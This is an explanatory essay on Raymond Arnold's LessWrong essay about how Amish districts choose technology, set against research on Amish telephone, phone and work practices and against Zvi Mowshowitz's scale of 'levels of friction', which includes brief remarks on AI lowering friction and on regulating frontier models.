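# The Amish as deliberate choosers of technology: Raymond Arnold's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz on friction, and AI

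## The essay, its author and its argument

Raymond Arnold published the short essay *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology* in 2019 under the username Raemon on LessWrong, a community blog and forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. He argues that the Amish consider how a device would change their community life and allow it only if they want that change, rather than rejecting modern technology as such. The anthology *The Engines of Cognition* later reprinted the essay, crediting it to Arnold in the contents list, directly after "Simple Rules of Law" by Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer on the site.

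The Amish are a Protestant group that split from the other Swiss and South German Anabaptists in 1693 and began settling in America in the eighteenth century. They numbered about 5,000 in 1920 and about 249,000 in 2010. The Old Order Amish are the horse-and-buggy churches of North America, which restrict cars, grid electricity and telephones. Their basic unit is the church district, a local congregation of thirty to forty households according to Friedman's *Are the Amish Anarchists?* (2011). No higher body has formal authority over a district, but in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, home of the oldest large settlement, the bishops meet twice a year and the older ones have considerable influence.

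Amish congregations, called districts, worship in members' homes and barns, so a district that outgrows the largest farmhouse has to split. A bishop leads each district, with two ministers and a deacon. Members nominate candidates for these posts and choose among them by lot, and those chosen serve for life without pay or formal training. Each district has an Ordnung, a body of largely unwritten rules about what members may own, use and wear. Twice a year, before communion, the leaders ask every member whether they agree with it. The Ordnung binds only people who accepted it as adults at baptism. A baptised member who breaks it and will not repent faces excommunication and shunning, which means other members will not eat with them or do business with them directly.

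### The argument and where it came from

Arnold based the essay on a single chapter of *Legal Systems Very Different from Ours*, a book by the economist and legal scholar David Friedman. The chapter is about law, and in it Friedman examines how a small group living under someone else's government can still make and enforce its own rules. In 2011 he had even presented the Amish as a working form of anarchy. He discusses technology because so many Amish rules concern it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), which summarizes a draft of the book, has roughly the same balance as Friedman's chapter. Most of its passage on the Amish covers shunning, bishops and the freedom to change congregations, with a few clauses on technology. Arnold reversed that balance and wrote mostly about technology.

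The essay opens by contrasting two rules a community could follow. The first is to refuse any technology that came after a chosen date, which Arnold phrases as "stick to technology from the 1800s". The second, which Arnold thinks is the real Amish rule, is to "carefully think about how technology will affect your culture" and keep what does what the community wants. The "strategic norm" of the title is a rule of the second kind. A group adopts it as a shared rule about a technology because of how they expect the rule to affect the way they live.

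The two rules give different results, and Amish practice fits the second much better, because no cut-off date can explain which devices the Amish accept. Old Order districts keep the telephone, a nineteenth-century invention, out of the house. Yet Friedman, replying to a commenter who thought the Amish were self-sufficient, listed fibreglass buggy shells, modern balers on horse-drawn wagons, batteries and gas-powered refrigerators among the things that various Amish people use.

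Friedman had already made the central point. In *Choose your own adventure*, a review of the book, Starrett quotes the sentence in which Friedman denies that the Amish think modern technology is wicked and says instead that "some specific technologies are likely to disrupt their social system". Arnold named the practice, gathered examples from different parts of the chapter, and explained one habit that looks like cheating.

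The first example is heating. A heater in one room draws the family together on a winter evening, while central heating lets everyone go off alone. Friedman took this from a young Amish woman who was explaining why her church frowns on central heating. "A space heater in the kitchen keeps the family together," she said. Arnold's retelling moves the heater to the living room and makes it electric. However, the Amish do not use public grid electricity, and most heat with wood or coal stoves, according to Amish America's *Three Ways Amish Heat Their Homes*. The reasoning still holds, since a coal stove gathers a family as well as an electric heater does. But according to the same guide, the stove is typically in the basement or on the first floor, and some homes have several stoves in different rooms. The single warm room comes from one woman's account of her church's rule, and it may not describe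 most Amish houses.

Tractors are a clearer example. Some Amish groups allow them only without rubber tires. A tractor on metal wheels can still work a field, but it is a poor way to get to town. The rule seems intended to allow farm work while preventing the travel that would scatter people.

Arnold regards cars and telephones as the most important things to keep out, because easy travel and easy talk lead step by step to full connection with the outside world. Some communities still let members borrow a telephone or car from a neighbour who is not Amish. Arnold admits that this might once have looked hypocritical, but it makes sense as a strategy. The aim was to add friction, meaning some cost, delay or annoyance, rather than to make a telephone call impossible.

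Arnold departs furthest from the source here. Friedman's chapter also reports the borrowing, of freezers as well as telephones, but says that a congregation keeps its ban on ownership and then permits borrowing to make the ban less inconvenient. Friedman treats the inconvenience as a problem that the district relieves, while Arnold treats it as the purpose of the rule. The history of the telephone partly supports both accounts. As Boyer (2008) describes it, the Amish saw that the telephone threatened communal ties but was plainly useful in everyday life. They banned landlines in individual homes and came to accept shared telephones in outdoor structures, with answering machines. A telephone at the end of the lane certainly adds friction, but Arnold offers no evidence on whether anybody put it there to make people walk or whether the walk was just a result of compromise.

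### What the summary leaves out

In Arnold's brief account of Amish government, districts decide by something like consensus ("I'm not sure I understood this", Arnold adds), but in practice members follow the bishop. Those who dislike the result can move to another district, an arrangement that Friedman calls competitive dictatorship and compares to a market in legal rules. Arnold sees it as a "semi-systematic exploration" of norms, with many small communities trying different ones. The idea is attractive, but Arnold gives no case of one district adopting a rule because it had worked in another, and districts would need to borrow in some such way for their variety to count as exploration.

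Arnold's essay does not mention shunning. It gives the impression that Amish rules rest on good judgement and the option to leave. In Friedman's chapter, they rest on increasingly severe penalties, from a private visit by the ministers, through public confession and a six-week ban, to excommunication. In several paragraphs reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of Legal Systems* (2017), Friedman also explains why so few people leave. He cites schooling that ends at eighth grade, courtship that may begin at fourteen, close family ties and a dark picture of the outside world, then allows that the Amish may simply be right about which life is better.

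Arnold's essay also leaves out religion. Many of the rules in the chapter cover buttons, bright colours, beards, jewellery and photographs rather than machines, and the Amish explain many of them as a matter of humility. The rules about technology belong to the same code, and people keep them partly because they have vowed before God to do so. Arnold wanted something secular readers could use, so he separated the technology rules from the rest of the code.

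The essay also omits how an Amish district changes its rules, a process much messier than the careful thought and decision that the word "strategic" suggests. The district Friedman describes has no legislature. Its Ordnung changes when enough members push at a boundary and the leaders do not object. Sometimes the leaders decide after several years that something they had tolerated was a mistake, and members have to give it up.

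According to the essay's first paragraph, Friedman's claims changed Arnold's idea of the Amish, but Arnold was not confident that the Amish "would endorse these claims as fair descriptions". That caution was justified, because Arnold was summarising Friedman, who was working from books. In the passages that Slate Star Codex reprints, Friedman remarks that those books were all positive and all written by sympathisers.

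### Why copying the Amish is hard

Arnold writes, "I wouldn't want to be Amish-in-particular," and spends the second half of the essay asking what people with other goals could learn from the Amish. Friends of Arnold's had stayed at a monastery where the evening rules left little to do but read or sleep, and they had found it easier there to make choices they approved of. Arnold sees several obstacles to following the Amish example, starting with working out what one's own goals are and whether enough people share them to support any rule stricter than "anything goes".

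The first is competition. A shop that closes on Sundays loses trade to one that opens, unless every shop closes. Arnold thinks the Amish escape this by cutting themselves off, so that no rival within their world opens on a Sunday. The chapter does not really support this. It describes Amish people who often do business with outsiders, and Friedman notes that they seem to do quite well at running small firms. They evidently get by despite competing with businesses that use cars and telephones. So either isolation protects them less than Arnold thinks, or they need less protection than he thinks. His worry still applies to groups whose goals lie in the outside world, where being slower than everyone else defeats the purpose.

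Arnold observes that the Amish have good enough relations with government to run their own legal system and win exemptions from school laws. He adds that a group hoping to act on their scale would need the same. It took some fighting to establish those relations. Starrett quotes Friedman's account of Social Security, the American public pension scheme, which became compulsory for the self-employed in 1955. Many Amish refused to pay, and the tax authorities began filing liens on farm animals and other assets. Congress did not grant an exemption until 1965. Some parents also went to jail over schooling before the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Amish children could leave school after eighth grade.

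The next obstacle is what Arnold calls a lack of "mid-scale coordination". A household can agree on a bedtime, but its members also have friends elsewhere, and Arnold's own attempts at one failed because the events worth going to ran past midnight. Everyone in that wider circle would have to change together, but there are too many of them for a house meeting, and they belong to no group that could decide for them. Amish church districts can make such decisions for their members, and Arnold's readers had nothing like them. A district includes most of a person's social life but is small enough to meet in a barn.

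Finally, some people do well with rules and structure and others with flexibility, and those who need structure do not all need the same kind. Arnold traces some of these needs to biology and others to decades of circumstance that nobody can undo quickly. The Amish presumably differ in the same ways, but a person who cannot bear one district's rules may find another district or decline baptism.

Arnold recommended trying out norms in individual lives, households and small organisations, where people can reach consensus or let one person decide. He favoured norms that are "locally stable", meaning that they keep working without cooperation from anyone outside the group. His two examples are a household whose internet goes off at ten in the evening and one whose lights turn reddish at night so that people get to sleep more easily. The Amish operate at the level of districts, a system Arnold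 admired, but for the time being he proposed imitating it on this smaller scale.

### Reception

LessWrong's moderators promoted the essay to "curated", a selection of posts they recommend to all readers. The moderator who announced this called the essay a "culture review" and said they were still thinking about it a month later, but would have liked more concrete detail on what the Amish do. Arnold replied that Friedman's chapter was already about as compact as it could be, so a fuller version of the essay would just be that chapter.

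The essay then went into the 2019 Review, in which members looked back over that year's posts and voted on them. There were 88 voters and 116 posts. Among the 61 voters with 1,000 or more karma (points that users earn when others vote for their writing), the essay tied for 44th with two other posts. The ranking measures how useful a small and like-minded readership found the idea. The vote did not check the essay's facts, and one reviewer who asked whether the Amish had really steered their culture at all admitted to not knowing much about them.

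Arnold's essay does not mention AI. The technologies in it are heaters, tractors, telephones, cars, a computer game, the household internet connection and the lights. The next piece in *The Engines of Cognition* is the introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization", a technical work on AI.

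## Do the Amish choose deliberately?

When Arnold writes that the Amish think carefully about how a technology will affect their culture, he is making three claims. The first is that their rules are based on the effects that people expect a device to have on the community, or have already seen. The second is that the community makes the decision, rather than each buyer. The third is that the decisions work, meaning that Amish life has gone roughly where its members wanted. The third doesn't follow from the first two, because a church could debate every device for years and still change in ways its members didn't want. The research supports the first two claims fairly well, with some exceptions, and the third only in part.

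### What the rules respond to

Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher at Arizona State University, told Quartz in 2018 that the Amish "use us as an experiment". He meant that they watch what a new device does to their neighbours and then decide whether they want it. When he asked one Amish man why he did not drive, the man told him to look at what cars had done to Wetmore's own society, and asked if he knew his neighbours' names. Wetmore admitted that he didn't. A minister quoted in Wetmore's 2007 article on Amish technology, which the website Peaceful Societies summarises, said that members at church council meetings try to work out how an invention will affect them "as a people, as a community, as a church".

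People gave these explanations to a visiting academic, in some cases long after their church had made the rule. A man who has never owned a car can give an excellent reason for an earlier generation's ban on cars without knowing whether it was their reason. The telephone is better evidence of deliberate choice, because the Amish of Lancaster County used it, saw something go wrong, and then gave it up.

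According to Diane Zimmerman Umble's *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (2003), fourteen telephone companies started up in the county between 1898 and 1912, and some Amish families joined party lines, on which several farms shared a wire. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* reprints an Old Order man's account of what followed, around 1910. Two women were talking on the line about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard every word. The quarrel reached the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones that way, they had better not have them. The Amish had tried the telephone themselves, so Wetmore's remark fits the car and the television better.

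According to the same account, the telephone was only one of the issues. The dispute split the church, and a fifth of its members left. Those who left, later known as the Beachy Amish, trace the break mainly to their unwillingness to practise shunning. So the telephone ban came out of a wider fight about church discipline, and it is hard to say how much the ban had to do with telephones themselves.

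The Old Order Mennonites, a related horse-and-buggy church in the same county, had many of the same worries but adopted a different rule. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones and in 1905 forbade members to hold shares in telephone companies. In 1907 his eldest and most conservative deacon pleaded with him to avoid a split, and Martin let lay members keep their telephones while denying them to the clergy. He too was considering effects on the community, but he made his decision because of the effect a ban would have.

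### Rules that mark a boundary

Wetmore also found that the Amish like some technologies because they confirm who the Amish are and set them apart from everyone else. The buggy keeps people close to home and at about the same speed as their neighbours, and it also identifies the driver as Amish. For some groups, marking identity may have become its main purpose. *In This Issue* (2016), a journal introduction, describes Christopher Petrovich's study of the Andy Weaver Amish, one of many Amish affiliations. Petrovich argues that the group's most noticeable markers came from its ministers' decisions over the years about new technologies, which they mostly rejected.

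The two motives are hard to tell apart, because separation from the world is itself one of the effects the Amish want. But a rule meant to mark them off from outsiders has little purpose for a device outsiders don't see, while a rule about family life should apply as much in the kitchen as on the road. In the 1980s a northern Indiana settlement argued over kerosene refrigerators, a case that *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) takes from earlier research by a scholar named Cong. Most members wanted the refrigerators, but some church leaders did not. Many churches eventually accepted them. Cong's explanation was that the refrigerators did not change the "key features" of Amish life, such as buggies, plain clothes and worship at home. Those features are highly visible, but outsiders see a refrigerator only if they visit the house.

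That supports identity marking, but cell phones are evidence against it. Ministers object to them more strongly than to refrigerators because a phone in a pocket is even less visible.

Religion, which Arnold left out, is another rival explanation, since members may keep the rules regardless of what the rules achieve. Umble describes the ideal of *Gelassenheit*, which means yielding to God and also to the church, its elders and its tradition. An Amish bishop interviewed by the historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, objected to cars and tractors because people need limits. When a horse gets tired, he said, you have to stop. His objection is both theology and a judgement about what motor vehicles do to people, and there is probably no point in asking which came first. But the religious basis of the rules means that an ordinary member can follow one faithfully without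 ever having weighed the merits of the device. Where members do weigh a device, it is mostly those arguing for or against a change who do so.

### Who decides

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who visited Amish communities for his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, gives the neatest account of how they decide on new technology. In Newport's retelling in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, an enthusiast asks the bishops for permission to try something new, and they usually agree. In Wetmore's version, nobody asks permission first. A man fed up with his axe starts using a chainsaw, his neighbours give him stern looks, and the district discusses whether to accept chainsaws at its next half-yearly meeting.

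Nolt describes something closer to Wetmore's version, and to the boundary-pushing in Friedman's chapter. The discussion before communion mostly reaffirms old custom, which leaves a lot of room to tinker with anything custom does not cover. A district may agree to keep telephones out of the house without saying how far away the shared one has to be, and people test how close they can put it. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide for them, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay approving a change or ignore one that members are gradually adopting. He has less power than the near-dictator in Friedman's chapter. In the refrigerator dispute, a conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left to form a stricter community in Michigan.

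The closest study of this is *Virtually Amish* (2022), for which the communication scholar Lindsay Ems studied two Old Order settlements in Indiana. She interviewed 34 business and church leaders between 2011 and 2014, according to her paper *Critical Making*, or 35 according to Nolt's (2023) review of the book. The business leaders have the strongest reasons to want new devices, and the church leaders are responsible for limiting them. We learn much less from her interviews about everyone else.

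One of her main informants, a minister and businessman she calls Noah, had put a gasoline engine on a corn picker when the rule was to pick corn with horses and people. He used it to pick his own corn and his brother-in-law's, and both men got into trouble. "The next year, everyone had an engine hooked to their corn picker," he told her. Noah's father had once tried the same thing.

Later Noah's construction company lost $200,000 through underpricing because it had no proper inventory system. As a minister, Noah was supposed to set an example, so he left it to his partner, Dan, to buy computers. Dan's father, a bishop who also worked at the company, told them they could not go on like this. The partners took him seriously enough to give legal ownership of the computers to an outside supplier of Mennonite background, on a handshake, but the employees kept the machines on their desks and used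 them every day. Noah thought the arrangement a bit silly and felt guilty about it. Ems asked whether it might be meant to make him feel guilty and so remind him of his values, and he agreed that it might. Because she suggested the idea, his agreement is weak evidence that anyone had planned it.

So individuals usually start a change, and the community can veto it. The veto works best on things that people can see and can still do without. Donald Kraybill, the best-known sociologist of the Amish, calls the results "bargains struck" between keeping a distinct identity and making a living. That description fits the cases of the corn picker and the computers better than Kelly's account of orderly trials does.

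### The black-box phone

Nolt reports that Amish builders began using cell phones in the early 1990s because they were putting up houses in developments that had no telephone lines yet. Many churches already allowed a business landline, and the cell phone looked like the same thing without the wire. Manufacturers then added text messages, cameras and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. Districts that had come to tolerate a telephone found they had let in the internet, which they had already rejected. Watching the neighbours first didn't prevent this, because the device changed after people had adopted it.

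In one settlement Ems studied, about a hundred construction crews left every day and needed to make calls from the road. Several ministers wanted members to give up the cell phones they already had. According to Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the ministers feared that private texting would help people carry on affairs and that smartphones would tempt them with pornography. The compromise was the black-box phone, an ordinary landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the cellular network. It draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter and can't send texts or connect to the internet. The prototype Ems saw was in a plywood case. The whole crew shares the phone, which is too bulky for a pocket, and people nearby can hear the conversation. Ministers hoped that with one in the van, nobody would need a phone of their own.

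The design is good evidence that the rules respond to a technology's effects, because the makers kept the function the crews needed and removed the ones the ministers feared. A ban on visible phones would have been enough if the only aim had been to look different from the neighbours.

Whether the box worked depends on the place. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania that had accepted what is evidently the same kind of device, and members there who owned cell phones had got rid of them. The districts knew the tradeoff was that people could easily bring a cordless telephone into the house. Elsewhere, people kept their cell phones. Ems repeatedly met people who owned one against their church's rules, and Noah, a minister, had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Nolt reports that by 2015 cell phones had been fairly common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for at least ten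 years. Nobody seems to have counted phones before and after the box arrived, and it would be even harder to find out whether the box prevented any affairs. It probably replaced cell phones where a district agreed to give them up together, and was just an additional telephone elsewhere.

Amish America's *The Amish “Black Box” Phone* says that growing numbers of Amish around the country use a black box phone daily. It also reproduces an advertisement from a Lancaster County directory for a box that can print faxes and emails, which brings back on paper some of what the first makers left out.

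Ems is fairly relaxed about people who keep a phone against the rule. She thinks they are adapting tools to their work while staying within Amish values, and she sees keeping devices out of sight as a form of respect for tradition. David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of American religion who reviewed her book in *Tech-savvy Amish* for Anabaptist World, replies that this is like saying his son respects his values because he breaks the rules only when his father is not looking. He describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against phones and computers but do little to stop business owners from using them. Weaver-Zercher's argument is stronger, because a rule that members break in private while ministers are half aware of it may still restrain them, but it is hard to call it the community's considered decision.

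An Amish businessman put the point more sharply in 2014, when parents in Lancaster County asked him to speak to their teenagers about phones. In Nolt's account, he argued that people cannot reliably make good choices without the church's help, and that a personal internet device hides their choices from the church. The church can easily notice a car in the barn, but if he is right, smartphones weaken the procedure a district would use to decide about them. The psychologist Charles Jantzi, whose 2017 article Weaver-Zercher discusses, leaned towards the same worry, thinking that social media might eventually undermine values central to Amish life.

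### Steering or drift

The reviewer in LessWrong's 2019 Review who questioned whether the Amish had steered their culture was asking about the third claim. If the Amish put great effort into shaping their society but got more or less random results, they would differ from both other Americans and what they had meant to be, and nobody could learn much from them about steering. The reviewer wanted to know which changes since the 1800s the Amish had intended, which had been forced on them, and which had just happened. The review also suggested that staying still is probably easier than moving in a chosen direction, which would give the Amish another advantage that Arnold's readers lack.

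The evidence from the telephone is mixed. The Lancaster Amish reversed a change that was already under way, which is a very clear case of steering. But after shared outdoor telephones came in, business owners gradually moved theirs closer to the shop. According to Peaceful Societies (2007), Amish men told a local newspaper that year that telephone use had become ubiquitous, although people still generally disapproved of telephones in the home. Telephone use has grown over the course of a century. People argued over many of the steps, but probably no one in 1910 was aiming for a cellular telephone in a plywood box. The church did control how fast the telephone came and where it could go, and it kept telephones out of the house for a very long time.

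Work is the harder case for Arnold. Wetmore says that the Amish value farming above any other occupation. Yet Ems, citing 2010 research by Charles Hurst and David McConnell on the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, says that farming has declined as the usual Amish occupation only in the last thirty years or so. Many Amish now build houses, make furniture or run shops. They have moved away from the work they value most without choosing to. High land prices are part of the cause, and Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) notes that they still push families out of Lancaster County into other states. The Amish also add to the pressure themselves, because their population doubles every twenty years and needs twice the farmland each time.

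The Amish did choose how to respond. In the 1960s and 1970s, new safety rules required dairy farmers to chill their milk, keep it moving and deliver it every day. Wetmore says some Amish communities stopped selling milk and made cheese. Others built propane refrigeration that didn't need the public grid, and persuaded the wholesalers to collect twice on Saturday so that nobody had to work on Sunday. Ems describes Wueschner's study of an Iowa settlement where one man opened a general store, with a gasoline-powered refrigerator and a solar-powered cash register, so he could keep working near home. These are forced changes, in the reviewer's terms, but the people facing them knew what they wanted to preserve and gave up other things for it.

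Many rural Amish used much the same technology as their neighbours until about a century ago, by Wetmore's account. They became different largely because everyone else changed, but staying still took a lot of work, since each new invention, from the car to the smartphone, forced another decision. The reviewer is right, though, that the Amish never had to agree on a new way of life. They could compare any proposal with the one they already had, which a group trying to build something new cannot do.

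The success of the Amish doesn't by itself show that they choose technology deliberately. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, in 3,285 districts, an increase of 32 percent since 2017. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of those children join the church. Wetmore told Quartz that the share who joined was about 75 percent when sociologists began studying the Amish closely in the 1960s and 1970s.

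Growth on this scale doesn't require good technology rules. With five children to a couple, a church that kept only half of them would still grow by about a quarter each generation. Retention is better evidence, but the close families, short schooling and threat of shunning that Friedman described would help keep people in whether or not anybody had chosen the rules wisely. Retention also rose in the decades when the Amish left farming and took up cell phones, so it can hardly show that they were right to resist either change. Retention is also high among the Wenger Mennonites, who come from the church in which Bishop Martin let lay members have telephones. They split from the other Old Order Mennonites of Lancaster County in 1927 because they refused the car, and they typically keep 95 percent or more of their young people, according to Penn State University Press.

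The population figures also have a selection effect. The Young Center counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so it leaves out the Beachy Amish, who drive. Several new factions have recently formed in Lancaster County, some much more progressive than others, and Amish America points out that if any of them adopts the car, its members will drop out of the Old Order total. A district that accepts the car therefore doesn't lower the success rate of the horse-and-buggy Amish.

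## How refusal is made to last: friction and the freedom to leave

A church district that refuses a device has to keep refusing it, because the device stays on sale in the nearest town and usually gets cheaper and more useful. Arnold's essay suggests two reasons Amish rules survive this pressure. Members who badly need a forbidden device can often get access to one with some trouble, and members who cannot accept their district's rules can join another district.

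### Borrowing the neighbour's telephone

Arnold argues that borrowing a telephone need not be hypocritical. He is right if the ban is meant to limit telephone use rather than condemn it. A farmer will walk across a field to the neighbour's telephone when his cow is sick, but probably not when he is merely bored. Callers decide for themselves which calls are worth the walk, so nobody else has to. Allowing this also protects the ban, since members who could never call a vet would soon press for telephones of their own.

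Such obstacles are still in use. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026) shows a solar-powered telephone shack on a Pennsylvania farm and profiles Allen Hoover, who has sold text-based business technology to Amish and traditional Mennonite customers for 21 years. Some congregations accept word-processing computers so that members can manage their farms and businesses better. A text-only computer can produce an invoice but can't play a film, so anyone who wants to watch one has to find another machine. Hoover says the work "has not made me a popular person", so people evidently disagree about how much friction is right.

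### Mowshowitz's scale

Six years after Arnold's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Levels of Friction* (2025) gave a general account of such obstacles, though it never mentions the Amish. It starts from a warning by Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, to "Beware Trivial Inconveniences". Alexander's point is that even a barrier people could easily get past makes them do a thing far less often. Mowshowitz then sorts activities by how hard they are in practice.

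| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic, the default, compulsory or heavily subsidised |
| 1 | Legal, advertised and available everywhere with hardly any effort |
| 2 | Available and mostly safe, but annoying to get |
| 3 | Illegal or tricky, with a risk of legal trouble or serious loss of status |
| 4 | Illegal, and others will try to stop you or ruin your life, as with murder |
| 5 | The world will mobilise to prevent it, as with terrorism |
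| 6 | Physically impossible, like perpetual motion |

A new law, a social norm, an invention or a software default can move an activity up or down the scale. An activity's level depends on what happens when somebody tries to do it. Mowshowitz thinks that building a house or letting a child play outside, though legal, can reach level 3 or even 4 if the obstacles are large enough.

The first of Mowshowitz's fourteen principles is that less friction is usually better, and he wants it to be much easier to build houses and power lines. But some friction is "load bearing", meaning that other arrangements depend on it. A shop can offer generous refunds because returning things is enough of a nuisance that few people abuse the offer. A handwritten thank-you note means something because it took time to write.

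People also respond to relative friction, so an option gains users when the alternatives become more annoying, even if the option itself hasn't changed. Changing the level of friction can alter the nature of an activity as well as how much of it people do. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article gave the example of Napster, which made copying music files so easy that it changed how people get music. Almost any recorded song is now available free or for a cheap subscription.

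Mowshowitz's main example is sports betting, which America recently moved from level 2 to level 1. Advertisements filled broadcasts and stadiums, and participation rose sharply. He says there is very strong evidence that the change was a mistake, but he doesn't want a ban. He would allow betting at physical premises and let determined people get around the rules online, as long as nobody pushes betting apps at everyone else. He writes that people can find an activity acceptable when it is annoying enough to do and unacceptable when it is not, and that "you're not a hypocrite to draw that distinction". Arnold had defended the borrowed telephone in much the same way.

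Where friction is necessary, Mowshowitz prefers the kind that wastes the least. He would rather people pay a tax or a fee than spend an hour on hold, because the money at least goes to somebody. One LessWrong reader objected that a price is always a bigger obstacle for people with less money.

The article discusses AI mainly as something that removes friction. Mowshowitz argues that it takes many tasks from level 2 to level 1, or makes them so easy that they are practically at level 0. Schoolwork breaks down first because effort was its purpose. In software, he wrote, applicants using AI had already flooded the public job portals, and only applications sent by a more difficult route still had a chance. Lawsuits could be next. Courts can cope partly because suing is slow and expensive, and cheap filings might overwhelm them even though defendants would have AI too.

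He wants ordinary use of AI to stay at level 1 wherever it poses no catastrophic risk. Developing frontier models "that might kill everyone" belongs at level 2, with the option of moving it to level 3 or 4 "on a dime", and with enough data-gathering to make that choice. (He treats gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step, separately in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.)

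### A car, a hired driver and a buggy

Amish travel is a good test of the scale. The levels below compare an ordinary rural family with a baptised member of an Old Order district. They are illustrative and do not come from Mowshowitz or any study of the Amish.

| Way of travelling | Without the Amish rule | Under the Amish rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Level 1: dealers advertise and nearly everyone has one | Level 3: the state permits it, but the owner risks excommunication |
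| Hiring a driver | Level 2: every trip costs money and takes arranging | Level 2: the same |
| Driving a buggy | Level 2: it needs a horse and patience, and looks odd | Level 1 or 0: every household has one |

The car seems closer to level 3 than to level 4, because an owner who sells it and repents can come back. There is still a case for level 4, since shunning can take away most of a person's social life.

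The rule does not change the hired driver's fee or the wait, but it should make hiring much more common because it removes the easier alternative. A Kentucky commenter on the website Amish America describes becoming the "Amish taxi driver" of an elderly man who came to Louisville by Greyhound bus and wanted to visit settlements that had no bus service.

Hiring drivers instead of owning cars also changes how people travel. Car owners have paid most of the cost before they set out, so one more trip to town is nearly free. Each trip with a hired driver has to be planned and paid for, which leaves room for weddings and hospital visits but discourages aimless driving. The fee goes to the driver, so by Mowshowitz's standard it is better friction than a pure waste of time. But it is weak friction for the rich, since an Amish contractor who can afford to hire a van every day has many of the advantages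 of owning one.

Mowshowitz would probably doubt the rule itself. He thinks pushing private, consensual activities up to level 3 or 4 tends to work out very badly, and he warns against it unless the activities do large harm to people who take no part in them. A defender of the Amish could reply that the car does such harm, because each family that starts driving to friends and shops elsewhere leaves the district a little emptier for the rest.

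Friction can also weaken over time. Mowshowitz says a community can relax a norm for a surprisingly long time with little effect before habits shift, slowly at first and then fast. The gradual move of shared telephones closer to the workshop fits this pattern. So do smartphones. Many districts officially place them at level 3, but a phone that nobody sees is in practice closer to level 2.

### Many bishops, many rules

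Friedman compares competitive dictatorship, in which bishops rule but members can move to another district, to the way hotels and restaurants are run. In the passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, customers have no vote on the menu but "an absolute vote on which one they patronize". A bishop whose rules are too strict or too lax for some families can lose them to a district that suits them better. Because families want different things, districts with quite different rules can all survive without anyone planning the variety.

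How far a family must go to change its rules depends on where it lives. Friedman explains that in some settlements each congregation has its own territory, so the family has to move house, though often not far. In others the congregations overlap, and a family can change church without moving. According to the Young Center's 2026 profile, the Holmes County and Lancaster County areas each have more than 300 church districts, but 54 percent of Amish settlements have only one. A family in a single-district settlement has to move to another settlement or help found a new one. Amish families founded 43 settlements in the past year, and the profile lists church and leadership conflicts among the usual reasons for doing so.

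Greksa and Korbin (2002) found that 14 to 20 percent of the children born in the Geauga settlement in north-east Ohio between 1928 and 1967 left for other settlements as adults. Land prices and marriages could account for many of those moves, so the figure doesn't show how many people were looking for different rules.

The restaurant comparison is weakest for the bishop. A restaurant owner loses income with every lost customer, but a bishop is unpaid and holds his post for life, so he may be content to see an unhappy family go. Pressure on him has to come from the members who stay, as it did in the refrigerator dispute that led to one bishop losing his position. Opposing him openly is awkward in a church that prizes agreement. *Managing Ideologies* (Kidder and Hostetler, 1990) treats Amish harmony as an ideology that can serve one side in a conflict, and an appeal to harmony presumably helps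 whoever already has authority.

Departures can also make a rule last longer, without any wisdom on anyone's part. When the people who most want cars leave for a church that allows them, the remaining members are more united against cars than the whole group was.

### What it costs to leave

Changing district is easy only for members in good standing. According to Slate Star Codex, if one district is shunning a person and another takes that person in, members of the first will shun everyone in the second. So a family that dislikes the telephone rule can move to another district, but a man who has installed a telephone and refused to give it up can't escape being shunned by moving.

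People who leave the Amish before baptism have broken no vow, so they are not formally shunned. Young people decide about baptism after rumspringa, a period from about sixteen to twenty-one when they socialise in groups away from home, according to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*.

A commenter on Friedman's 2011 post denied that this choice was voluntary in any meaningful sense, because refusing the rules meant never seeing one's parents again. Friedman replied that the commenter was confusing people who never join with people who join and then break the rules. He was right about the formal penalties, but a researcher writing in Amish America's *Why do Amish people leave their communities?* found that families vary a lot in how they react in practice.

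The same commenter's stronger argument was that few people leave the Amish, but hardly any adults with a free choice join them. According to Amish America, the demographers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff counted only 154 converts in nearly a century, and many of those later left. Districts therefore compete almost entirely for people who grew up Amish, which is an odd sort of market. The low number of converts doesn't prove that people born Amish stay against their will, since a convert has to learn a language and a whole way of life. Friction seems to affect joining too, because 24 of the 154 had joined a small network of churches in Maine that worship in English.

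Schooling that ends at eighth grade makes leaving harder for everybody, baptised or not, because a young adult who leaves has to look for work without a high-school education. Some manage very well. Peaceful Societies summarises a 2006 survey by Paul Nisley of professionals who had left the Amish and gone on to higher education, many of whom still treasured their background. But the survey covered only people for whom leaving had worked out. Anderson told Penn State that those who leave tend to stay close to Amish communities, so many of them don't break away completely.

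MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6 percent leave from the more traditional families, compared with about half of the children of the most progressive Amish. This suggests that strict rules are not what drives people out. Kraybill attributes the difference to conservative groups living in more secluded places and finding the outside world more intimidating. Progressive families already live much like the churches that permit cars, so leaving is a smaller change for them.

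Kraybill's explanation doesn't fit everywhere. In Geauga, most men moved from farming to wage work, which should have increased their contact with the outside world. Yet Greksa and Korbin found that the share of children leaving the church fell from about 30 percent to 5 percent.

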